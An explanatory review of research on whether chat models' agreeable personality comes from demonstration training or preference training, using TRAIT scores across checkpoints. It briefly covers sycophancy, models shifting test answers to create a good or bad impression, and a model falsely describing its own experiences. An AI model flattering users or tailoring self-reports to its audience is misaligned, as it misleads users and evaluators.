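# Demonstrations or preference training: where the agreeable personality of chat models comes from

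## How is a chat model trained, and where could its agreeable manner come from?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. Chat models tend to score as agreeable, conscientious and calm on personality tests adapted from human psychology. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test built from 8,000 everyday situations. On this test, GPT-4 scored 86 out of 100 for agreeableness and a Claude model scored 87. Both scored between 0 and 11 on each of three antisocial traits.

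Lee and colleagues use "personality" to mean an enduring pattern in behaviour and language, without claiming anything about an inner mechanism. Two stages of training are plausible sources of this pattern. In one, the model learns to imitate written answers. In a later one, training rewards the answers that people or other models prefer. The model may also have been able to produce the pattern before either stage began.

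### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text from web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

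Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text predictor into something that replies. Developers collect demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a full answer, and train the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the written answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all demonstrations. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds only about 0.7. Training therefore makes the tokens of the written answers more likely. Developers usually leave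 the prompt out of the sum so that the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions.

Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that learns to give the better answer the higher score. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both methods also discourage the chat model from moving far from a reference model, usually the checkpoint (saved copy) that SFT produced.

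Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. These checks don't directly assess the model's manner. The stage can also be small. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts for RLVR. However, reinforcement learning at this stage isn't always limited to checkable tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose reasoning versions were also trained with reinforcement learning on general chat, including prompts with no verifiable answer.

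InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3, made it standard to train on demonstrations and then on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. About 40 hired contractors wrote demonstrations for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine model outputs at a time, and their rankings on 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for departing from the SFT model.

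The same pool of contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations and ranked its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had selected them partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs, so a courteous manner could have come from either the demonstrations or the rankings. The evaluation does not settle which. The contractors preferred the SFT outputs to GPT-3's and liked the RLHF outputs better still, but a general preference does not show which traits changed.

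### One prompt under both methods

Lambert illustrates differences in style with two replies to a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply first acknowledges that the situation is stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests one practice run, a couple of points to get across, and rest. Either training method can use these two replies.

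| Method | What the training example contains | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The prompt and the warm reply | Makes each token of the warm reply likelier after this prompt |
| Preference training | The prompt, the warm reply marked as chosen and the blunt reply marked as rejected | Makes the warm reply as a whole likelier relative to the blunt one |

SFT trains the model to reproduce every part of the warm reply, including its sympathy, advice, length and punctuation. The example doesn't include the blunt reply, so it contains no information that bluntness is worse. Enough warm demonstrations will still make blunt replies rare. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of warm wording lowers the total probability of all other wording.

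How well preference training can shape a trait depends on whether the paired answers differ in that trait. In the example, both replies recommend practice and rest, so the push towards that advice in the chosen answer and the push away from it in the rejected answer largely cancel. The replies differ mostly in sympathy, but also in length. The warm reply has about twice as many words, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to write more as readily as it learns to be kind. If both replies were equally warm and one contained a factual mistake, the pair would teach accuracy and almost nothing about warmth.

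### Traits and tests

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard description of human personality along five dimensions. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) briefly defines openness as imagination and curiosity, and conscientiousness as organization, self-discipline and reliability. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and assertiveness, and agreeableness covers compassion, cooperation, trust and kindness. Neuroticism is a proneness to anxiety, anger or depression, so a "calm" model is one that scores low on it. Many studies add the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and low empathy). A model's scores on several such traits make up its trait profile.

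In the list of facets that Lee and colleagues use, agreeableness includes compliance as well as altruism and tender-mindedness. A high score may therefore reflect kindness or a readiness to give way. A readiness to give way is close to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user instead of being accurate.

Researchers score models in three ways. The oldest is the self-report questionnaire, in which the model rates how well statements such as "I'm outgoing and sociable" describe it. The Big Five Inventory has 44 such items and the longer IPIP-NEO has 300. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) used a yes-or-no variant, which asked the model whether it would say a given statement and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Questionnaires written for people work poorly on models. Lee and colleagues found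 that eight tuned models refused about half of the items when they could answer in their own words.

TRAIT measures personality through a model's choices in specific situations rather than its descriptions of itself. Lee and colleagues expanded 71 items from human questionnaires into 8,000 scenarios, using GPT-4 and a large database of everyday events. In one extraversion item, the speaker goes for walks to clear their mind, has begun inviting friends, and finds the walks sociable but no longer peaceful. The high-extraversion options are to keep the social walks or ask a new friend to a mindfulness class, and the low-extraversion options are to walk alone or take up a quiet hobby. Every item has two high and two low options, and the score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to them. Two psychology professionals, given a sample of 200 items, identified the intended level 97.5% of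 the time.

Judged free text, in which a second model rates the model's answers to open prompts, comes closest to ordinary use. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had a judge model score replies from 0 to 100 for qualities such as sycophancy and impoliteness, and checked its scores against human ratings. Psychologists have also linked traits to vocabulary. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) summarizes findings that agreeable people favour communal and affectionate words such as "family", and that conscientious people write about achievement and avoid swearing. But these markers come from human writers, and a polite reply about a spreadsheet contains few of them for a judge to use.

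A model's measured personality can depend on the test. Using self-report questionnaires, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports elevated extraversion and openness in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral. On TRAIT, Lee and colleagues found that tuned models scored lower than base models on both traits, averaging 32.8 against 46.9 on extraversion and 56.3 against 67.8 on openness. The two studies tested different models, so the test format may not fully explain the difference. Both studies found high agreeableness and high conscientiousness, so these are the best-supported parts of the profile to explain.

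### Three accounts of the profile

According to the demonstration account, whoever wrote the demonstrations was patient, orderly and polite, and the model learned to imitate that manner along with the format during SFT. The closest systematic evidence for this view concerns opinions rather than personality traits. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on contested topics such as immigration, and found that SFT generally established these stances and that preference training on standard datasets rarely changed them much. Because a stance on immigration differs from a friendly tone, this result makes the demonstration account plausible for personality but doesn't establish it.

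The preference account is older and perhaps more intuitive. People give better ratings to pleasant answers, so training for ratings yields a pleasant model. Perez and colleagues tested models after 0 to 1,000 steps of RLHF and found that RLHF greatly increased agreement with agreeable and conscientious statements and disagreement with Dark Triad ones. The Dark Triad result is striking because the raters in that project had rewarded only helpfulness, with no separate training for harmlessness. But the comparison started from a pretrained model and included no checkpoint trained only on demonstrations. *RealBehavior* (2023) also attributes the high agreeableness and conscientiousness of OpenAI's models to RLHF. Lambert similarly attributes the question-and-answer format to SFT and the warm, engaging style to RLHF.

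Some evidence supports the mechanism this account depends on. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of answers in a human preference dataset by 23 features and reports that matching the user's beliefs was among the most consistent predictors of which answer people chose. The effect may be modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, across three preference datasets, preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, with many ties. The widest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

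A third view, the selection account, is that the agreeable manner originates earlier, in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lambert's similar "elicitation" view is that later training amplifies useful behaviours the base model already contains. Either demonstrations or preferences could do the selecting, so the selection account conflicts with the other two only if they hold that a training stage creates the manner from nothing.

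The accounts lead to different expectations about scores.

| Account | Base model | After SFT | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations set the profile | Weak or mixed profile | Large move towards the manner of the demonstrations | Little further change |
| Preference training sets it | Weak or mixed profile | Modest move | Large move towards the manner that raters prefer |
| Both select something already present | Weak by default, agreeable when the prompt calls for such a character | Large move if the demonstrations single out that character | The same character, stronger or weaker |

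The top and bottom rows will be hard to distinguish by scores alone, since both allow a jump at SFT, so other evidence is needed. If demonstrations create the manner, different demonstrations should give the same base model different profiles. If they mainly select it, a small number should be enough, and a base model should be able to show the agreeable character with a suitable prompt and no further training.

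### The stage change

To compare the predictions with data, it helps to have one simple quantity. The stage change is a trait score after a stage minus the score before it:

$$\Delta_{\text{stage}} = s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}$$

Bhatia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to stances and call it drift magnitude. Stage changes add up, so the distance from a base model to its finished chat version is

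$$s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{base}} = \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{preference}} + \Delta_{\text{RLVR}}$$

A study that tests a model only before the first of these stages and after the last can measure the total change, but not how much each stage contributed. Suppose a model's agreeableness score rises from 60 to 85, and RLVR doesn't change it. The 25-point rise could be 24 points from SFT and 1 from preference training, or the reverse. SFT could even have added 35 points and preference training removed 10.

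Published comparisons have this problem. *MTI* (2026), which profiles the temperament of AI systems from their behaviour, compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with its Instruct version. Compliance was 0.00 in the base model and 0.50 in the Instruct model, while sociality hardly differed. The paper attributes these differences to RLHF, but Meta had also put the Instruct model through SFT, and comparing only these two versions cannot show which stage caused the change. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares six small base models with their chat versions and finds more stable and coherent questionnaire profiles after tuning, but it also leaves out the stages in between.

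Some model families have public checkpoints from separate stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, SFT, DPO and final versions of several sizes of OLMo 2 and of newer OLMo models, as well as SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Anyone can compare these versions to measure directly what changes between stages.

Even a complete set of checkpoints is not a controlled experiment, because developers change the training data and the training method together, and preference training always starts from a model that SFT has already altered. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns for this reason that comparisons between public checkpoints do not isolate the effect of a training objective. In its results on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, failures on a recall task fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT, then only to 49 and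 48 in the two later stages. SFT evidently changes how well a model can do a test as well as its manner, and a personality score may reflect both.

Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. The base checkpoint has therefore already learned from something like demonstrations, so measuring a later stage's change from that checkpoint may understate what demonstrations contribute.

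## What do personality scores show before and after each training stage?

The most direct comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran the TRAIT personality test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and two chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built from it. Tülu 2 SFT was trained on demonstrations, and Tülu 2 DPO adds preference training. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreeableness rose from 53.2 in the base model to 76.0 after the demonstrations and was 75.4 after preference training, so the demonstrations account for the whole rise in these scores.

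The same paper's results for Mistral 7B look quite different. The base model already scored 73.8 for agreeableness, and its score did not change after SFT, then fell after DPO. How much we can conclude from either result depends on what a TRAIT score measures.

### How TRAIT turns answers into a score

To build the test's 8,000 scenarios, Lee and colleagues first had GPT-4 expand the 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 narrower descriptions, 200 for each of the eight traits. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones. For each description, they drew 20 random situations from the database of about 6.5 million everyday events. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant situations and wrote a short scenario and question for each, for a total of 1,000 questions per trait.

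The published examples are mostly requests for advice. In one agreeableness item, the user has fallen for a close friend, Lili, and wonders how to tell her. The high-scoring options are to write her a gentle letter or to talk in a cosy, familiar place. The low-scoring options are to tell her directly at the next meeting or to raise the subject as a practical matter. A high agreeableness score therefore means the model tends to favour considerate advice. A high neuroticism score means it leans towards anxious options, whether or not it describes itself as anxious.

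The model does not write an answer. Instead, the testers read off the probability it gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Models often favour a letter whatever it stands for, so the testers present each question twice, first with the high options at A and C and then with them at B and D. They average each option's probability over the two arrangements and count the option with the highest average as the model's choice. The score for trait $t$ is the percentage of questions on which that choice is a high option:

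$$s_t = \frac{100}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{o}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i^{(1)}(o)+p_i^{(2)}(o)\right)\in \text{High}_i\right]$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of questions for the trait, and $p_i^{(1)}(o)$ and $p_i^{(2)}(o)$ are the probabilities of option $o$ on question $i$ in the two arrangements. The bracket is 1 when the most likely option is a high one and 0 otherwise. A model that chose at random would score about 50.

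This rule discards how strong a preference is. Suppose a model gives averaged probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 to the two high options, and 0.35 and 0.10 to the two low ones. The high options total 0.55, but the question counts as low because the most probable single option is a low one. If many questions are this close, a slight shift in probabilities can change the score a lot.

Small differences between scores aren't very reliable. With 1,000 questions per trait, one point is ten questions, and the standard error of a score near 75 would be about 1.4 points if the questions were independent. They aren't quite independent, since each description is used in five questions. Answers also depend a good deal on the situation. For slightly more than half of the agreeableness descriptions, the models Lee and colleagues tested chose a high option in two or three of the five scenarios, so they rarely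 leaned the same way in all five.

### From Llama 2 to Tülu 2

Lee and colleagues asked each model the questions using three instruction templates, which differ only in the wording around the question. The table gives the mean over the three. It includes Llama 2 Chat, which Meta made from the same base model with its own SFT and RLHF. The "SFT share" is the change during SFT divided by the total change from Llama 2 to Tülu 2 DPO.

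| Trait | Llama 2 7B (base) | Tülu 2 SFT | Tülu 2 DPO | SFT share | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 103% | 76.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 99% | 81.6 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 99% | 47.2 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 115% | 38.9 |
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 82% | 60.4 |
| Psychopathy | 48.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 93% | 21.4 |
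| Machiavellianism | 42.7 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 96% | 29.9 |
| Narcissism | 42.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 96% | 19.4 |

A share above 100% means SFT moved the score past its final value and DPO brought it partway back. Neuroticism, for instance, fell by 13.7 points during SFT and rose by 1.8 during DPO. No Big Five score moved by more than 1.8 points during DPO, and the largest change in any trait was a 2.8-point fall in psychopathy. Lee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, their name for SFT, largely sets the model's personality and that preference tuning has a marginal effect, and the scores support this for Tülu 2.

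SFT lowered extraversion by 19.8 points, almost as much as it raised agreeableness. People generally regard sociability as a good quality, so SFT did not simply push every score towards the socially attractive end. The resulting profile is considerate and orderly but rather reserved, and Lee and colleagues liken it to what people want in a teaching assistant.

Llama 2 Chat reached almost exactly the same agreeableness as Tülu 2 with a different training recipe, but the two models differ on other traits. Llama 2 Chat is more extraverted and scores about twice as high on Machiavellianism. Its neuroticism is 5 points above the base model's, while Tülu 2's is about 12 points below it. The study has no SFT-only checkpoint of Llama 2 Chat, so these scores can't separate the effects of Meta's two training stages.

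### How far the wording of the test matters

Lee and colleagues report somewhat different changes from the ones above in the main part of their paper. At SFT, agreeableness rose by 22.9 points, from 51.8 to 74.7, and neuroticism fell by 16.5, from 34.6 to 18.1. Both figures come from the first template alone, and all 16 of the paper's stage changes, for eight traits at two stages, match that template. Readers can calculate the changes under the other templates from the scores in the appendix.

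| Template | Agreeableness: SFT, then DPO | Neuroticism: SFT, then DPO | Psychopathy: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22.9, +0.6 | −16.5, +2.7 | −49.8, −1.4 |
| 2 | +20.1, +0.5 | −0.6, +0.8 | −32.4, −1.4 |
| 3 | +25.3, −3.0 | −24.0, +2.0 | −24.0, −5.5 |
| Mean | +22.8, −0.6 | −13.7, +1.8 | −35.4, −2.8 |

The rise in agreeableness is at least 20 points under every template, while the change at DPO is small each time and varies in direction. Conscientiousness rises just as consistently, by 9 to 11 points.

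The fall in neuroticism is much less certain. The base model scored 34.6, 19.9 and 47.1 under the three templates, and after SFT the scores were 18.1, 19.3 and 23.1. The demonstrations therefore made the score depend less on the test's wording, but whether they also made the model calmer depends on the template, since the score barely changed under the second.

Psychopathy fell under all three templates, but the drop ranged from 24 to 50 points. Tülu 2 SFT scored 6.8 and 4.1 under the first two templates and 27.2 under the third, so the chat model's psychopathy score still depended on wording. The paper reports an average fall of about 81% across the Dark Triad, but the fall is closer to 72% when calculated from the three-template means.

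The scores of much larger and newer models also change with the framing of the test. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, used TRAIT to score seven chat models on the Dark Triad, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the baseline condition, they told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In other conditions, they presented the test as part of hiring for a psychological treatment centre or as an evaluation for a court. Most models scored lower when the setting rewarded a good impression and higher when it rewarded a bad one. The hiring scenarios generally had a larger effect than the court scenarios, and explicit instructions to make a bad impression changed scores much more than the setting alone. Because all seven were finished chat models, the experiment can't show which stage of training made them responsive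 to framing. But it suggests that one score under one prompt is a poor summary of a checkpoint, and that a change between stages is weak evidence unless it appears under several prompts.

### Mistral, Zephyr and other exceptions

Only one other family in the study, built on Mistral 7B, has scores for the base, SFT and DPO versions. Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B on demonstrations and then used DPO to produce a chat model called Zephyr.

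| Trait (three-template mean) | Mistral 7B (base) | Mistral SFT | Zephyr (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 86.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Extraversion | 41.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Neuroticism | 18.2 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| Openness | 70.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Psychopathy | 11.9 | 1.8 | 8.5 |

Before any chat fine-tuning, Mistral 7B scored 73.8 for agreeableness on TRAIT, nearly as high as Tülu 2 after SFT. Training on demonstrations raised Mistral's conscientiousness and lowered its psychopathy but left its agreeableness unchanged. Since the base model already scored this high, demonstrations can't be the only source of a high agreeableness score.

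The preference stage is harder still to fit into the pattern of Tülu 2. Between Mistral SFT and Zephyr, agreeableness fell under all three templates, by 3.2, 8.7 and 7.4 points. Neuroticism rose under all three, by 11.9, 17.7 and 21.2. Neither shift is an accident of wording, and the neuroticism shift is far larger than sampling error. Of the total rise of 21.8 points in neuroticism from Mistral 7B to Zephyr, 78% came at DPO. (The small rise in psychopathy is less certain, since nearly all of it comes from the third template.)

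After preference training, Zephyr was less agreeable and more neurotic than its SFT version. This is a counterexample to the claim that preference training hardly affects the profile. It also fits poorly with the preference account, which predicts that training on preferred answers makes models more agreeable and less neurotic.

The other open model families in the score tables have only a base and a final version. They help explain why Llama 2 and Mistral look so different.

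| Base model and chat version | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 Chat | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 |
| OLMo 7B and OLMo Instruct | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
| Gemma 2B and Gemma Instruct | 58.5 → 70.5 | 29.2 → 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 Instruct | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 |
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr | 73.8 → 67.2 | 18.2 → 40.0 |

The chat versions score within about 10 points of one another on agreeableness, from 66.7 to 76.6, while the base models range over more than 20. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on where the base model starts. Llama 2 started far below the chat models' scores, and Mistral 7B started close to them. Because a model that gains 23 points at SFT and one that gains none can end up about equally agreeable, it would be wrong to infer that only the first model's demonstrations taught the trait.

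OLMo 7B's low starting scores are also hard to interpret, because they lie between 40 and 61 on all eight traits, close to what random choice would produce. Conscientiousness rose by 27 points and agreeableness by 11 between the base and Instruct versions. Lee and colleagues used an SFT version of OLMo to check their test's reliability but left it out of their score tables, so we can't tell how much of each change came from each training stage.

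*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also reports near-chance scores. The team trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and ran TRAIT on them before any chat training. A model whose pretraining data contained little discussion of AI scored closer to chance than the others. The prompts cast the model as an AI system, and the researchers suggest that it had a poor idea of how such a system should behave. A base score near 50 may reflect that sort of uncertainty, or trouble with multiple-choice questions, rather than a middling personality.

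Chat training does not consistently make models calmer on TRAIT. In four of the five pairs, the chat version scored higher on neuroticism than its base model, while the chat versions of Tülu 2 and OLMo scored lower. This is surprising because chat models are commonly described as calm.

Questionnaire comparisons give a more flattering picture. *The Personality Illusion* puts tuned models about half a standard deviation above base models on agreeableness and a full standard deviation below them on neuroticism. The rise in agreeableness also appears in more recent model families. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four base models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions on agreeableness and two values, benevolence (concern for people close by) and universalism (concern for everyone). Scores rose in 11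 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the questionnaires' rating scales. On a second measure in the same paper, however, they rose in seven cases and fell in five. Neither paper separates the effects of the training stages.

### What the training data contained

Lee and colleagues also looked for the cause of the Tülu 2 result in the training data. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the TRAIT questions to classify text. The classifier identifies which of the eight traits is most relevant to a text, then labels the text as high or low in that trait. They ran it on the mix of demonstrations used for Tülu 2's SFT and on UltraFeedback, the preference pairs used for its DPO.

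For demonstrations, the balance for a trait is the percentage of texts with the "high" label minus the percentage with the "low" label:

$$d_t = p^{\text{high}}_t - p^{\text{low}}_t$$

For preference pairs, it is the balance of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones:

$$T_t = d_t^{\text{chosen}} - d_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

Suppose 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers express high conscientiousness, and 3% of each express low conscientiousness. Then $d_t$ is 3 for both groups and $T_t$ is zero. Both groups lean towards conscientiousness, but the chosen answers don't lean further than the rejected ones.

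Lee and colleagues found that the demonstrations leaned toward the high or low end of the traits, while UltraFeedback was almost perfectly balanced. For seven of the eight traits, the model's score changed at SFT in the direction the demonstrations leaned. They conclude that the composition of the data is critical, which is sensible and would explain why DPO changed Tülu 2 so little.

The two datasets probably differ less than they appear to in the paper, which seems to give the balance for the demonstrations in percentage points and the balance for UltraFeedback as a fraction. The label shares for the demonstrations add up to about 93, as percentages would after some unusable labels were removed, while the shares for UltraFeedback add up to about 1. The table multiplies the UltraFeedback figures by 100 to correct for this.

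| Trait | Balance of Tülu 2 demonstrations | Balance of UltraFeedback pairs, rescaled | Score change at SFT (template 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.80 | −0.43 | +22.9 |
| Conscientiousness | +2.70 | −0.19 | +10.4 |
| Extraversion | −1.56 | +0.02 | −22.9 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −16.5 |
| Openness | −31.07 | +0.25 | −8.2 |
| Psychopathy | −0.26 | +0.26 | −49.8 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.01 | −0.09 | −35.4 |
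| Narcissism | +0.09 | −0.07 | −37.7 |

When both datasets are measured in the same units, the demonstrations still lean more strongly than the preference data on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness. The two datasets are about equally close to balance on neuroticism and psychopathy, but SFT changed both scores a lot and DPO hardly changed either.

The size of the lean is also a poor predictor of the size of the change. The demonstrations lean by far the most on openness, which moved the least, and hardly at all on Machiavellianism, which fell by 35 points. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between data balance and score change, averaged over several tuned models, but they exclude openness as an outlier. With openness included, the correlation calculated from their published figures is about 0.19. The match in sign for seven of the eight traits is also weaker evidence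 than it seems, because the traits do not vary independently. In the paper's tests on models, the three Dark Triad traits correlate with one another at 0.90 or above.

Part of the problem may be the classifier, which has to assign every text to one of eight traits, even texts with no obvious personality, such as a worked sum or a piece of code. It labeled 41% of the demonstrations "low openness" and gave fewer than 3% an agreeableness label, high or low. A courteous explanation of a spreadsheet formula might be labeled low openness because its content is conventional, and the label would then not reflect its courtesy. Lee and colleagues checked the classifier on short questionnaire statements, which are a different kind of text from an assistant's long answers. On those statements, it found the right trait about 65% of the time and the right level about 94% of the time.

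They also ran the same classifier on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from Anthropic, and found it less balanced than UltraFeedback. The classifier labelled 20.9% of chosen answers "high psychopathy" and 9.2% "low psychopathy", compared with 26.3% and 6.3% of rejected answers. That gives a balance of about −8.3 percentage points, so these pairs favour the less psychopathic answer. Training on them might lower psychopathy more than training on UltraFeedback did.

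Some evidence suggests that preference pairs chosen for their traits can change personality scores. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) used DPO to train Llama 2 Chat on answers to the Big Five Inventory, and its Dark Triad scores fell. The small change in Tülu 2 at DPO is therefore better explained by UltraFeedback than by a limit on preference training. Neither explanation accounts for Zephyr's higher neuroticism, which Lee and colleagues don't trace to any feature of its training pairs.

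### The older evidence from OpenAI's models

Before researchers had public checkpoints from each training stage, they compared successive models in OpenAI's GPT series. *RealBehavior* is the most useful of these comparisons because two of its three models differ mainly in whether they were trained with RLHF. It reports that OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 on human-written demonstrations and outputs distilled from other models. OpenAI used a similar method for text-davinci-002, but started from a base model that had also been trained on code, and then added RLHF to text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003.

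The researchers gave all three models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 120 items and one with 100, and converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 5. On the longer questionnaire, agreeableness was 2.66 in the first model, 2.89 in the second and 4.20 in the third. On the shorter one, it was 3.42, 3.51 and 4.39. Conscientiousness followed the same pattern, rising from 3.25 to 4.67 on the longer questionnaire at the step that added RLHF. Emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, rose by 0.50 on one questionnaire and 1.22 on the other.

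These are the results that the preference account predicts. Two models trained mainly on demonstrations had similar and unremarkable scores, and the profile appeared when OpenAI added RLHF. The agreeableness and conscientiousness scores were also reliable by the usual standards. Repeated runs agreed closely, and the items within each trait agreed with one another about as well as they do in people. (Extraversion failed both checks on the longer questionnaire, so its scores mean little.)

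The OpenAI result does not necessarily contradict the Tülu 2 result, because the OpenAI step used RLHF, the Tülu 2 step used DPO, and the preferences came from different sources. A reward model trained on the judgments of raters who were looking for harmful text could well have had a stronger effect on agreeableness than UltraFeedback did. But outsiders could access the OpenAI models only through the company's interface, so they cannot check whether RLHF was the only change. The comparison also lacks a base model, so the contribution of the demonstrations remains unknown.

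Li and colleagues tested a base model, the original GPT-3, but no version trained on demonstrations alone. On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-3 scored 3.30 for agreeableness, compared with 3.87 for text-davinci-003 and 4.44 for GPT-4. On the Dark Triad, psychopathy fell from 2.93 in GPT-3 to 2.51 in text-davinci-003, but Machiavellianism rose from 3.13 to 3.54 and narcissism from 3.02 to 3.49. On TRAIT, by contrast, all three traits fell sharply between Llama 2 and Tülu 2.

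In *RealBehavior*, the first two models mostly chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". A model that did this on every item would score exactly 3 on every trait, however it behaved in conversation. Only text-davinci-003 began to choose the extreme options, so some of its rise in agreeableness may come from choosing the middle option less often.

The researchers tried to rule this out with a second test. They asked each model to describe what it would do on everyday occasions, such as a party or a job interview, and had classifiers judge the descriptions. Positive tendencies again increased from one model to the next on all five traits. The test has some value because it doesn't use a rating scale with a middle option, but it still relies on the model's description of itself. In one published answer, text-davinci-003, which has never been to a party, wrote that it likes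 to meet new people at parties and let loose.

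## Is the jump after demonstrations a change in character or a new ability to take the test?

Llama 2's agreeableness score on TRAIT rose by about 23 points after training on demonstrations. The model may have begun to favour considerate advice. It may also have had no consistent way of answering multiple-choice questions until it learned one from the demonstrations. Given four lettered options, a base model may favour one letter for reasons unrelated to their content, and its score will then land near the middle of the scale without reflecting any trait.

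### What a model scores without reading the questions

A model that picks at random has an expected score of 50 on TRAIT, because two of the four options count as high. With 1,000 questions per trait, the standard error is $100\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or about 1.6 points, so random answering would nearly always give a score between 47 and 53. Llama 2's agreeableness score is inside that range under two of the three templates (51.8 and 49.9) and above it under the other (58.0).

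A fixed preference for one letter has a similar effect. Each question is presented twice, with high and low options swapping places. A model that always favours A will therefore give about the same average probability to the high option listed as A the first time and the low option listed as A the second time. Very small differences then decide which one counts as its choice.

On a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, random answers average 3. A model that gives the same rating to every statement also ends up near 3 if half of the statements are reverse-keyed. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed statement counts against the trait, as "I keep my cool" does for neuroticism. If 40% of the statements are reverse-keyed, a model that always answers 5 scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4.

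The base version of PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google model, shows how uninformative such scores can be. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* gave each model two Big Five questionnaires 1,250 times, combining 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions and the rating scale. It describes PaLM's score distributions as "nearly uniform". For each trait on the Big Five Inventory, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 scores had the same value.

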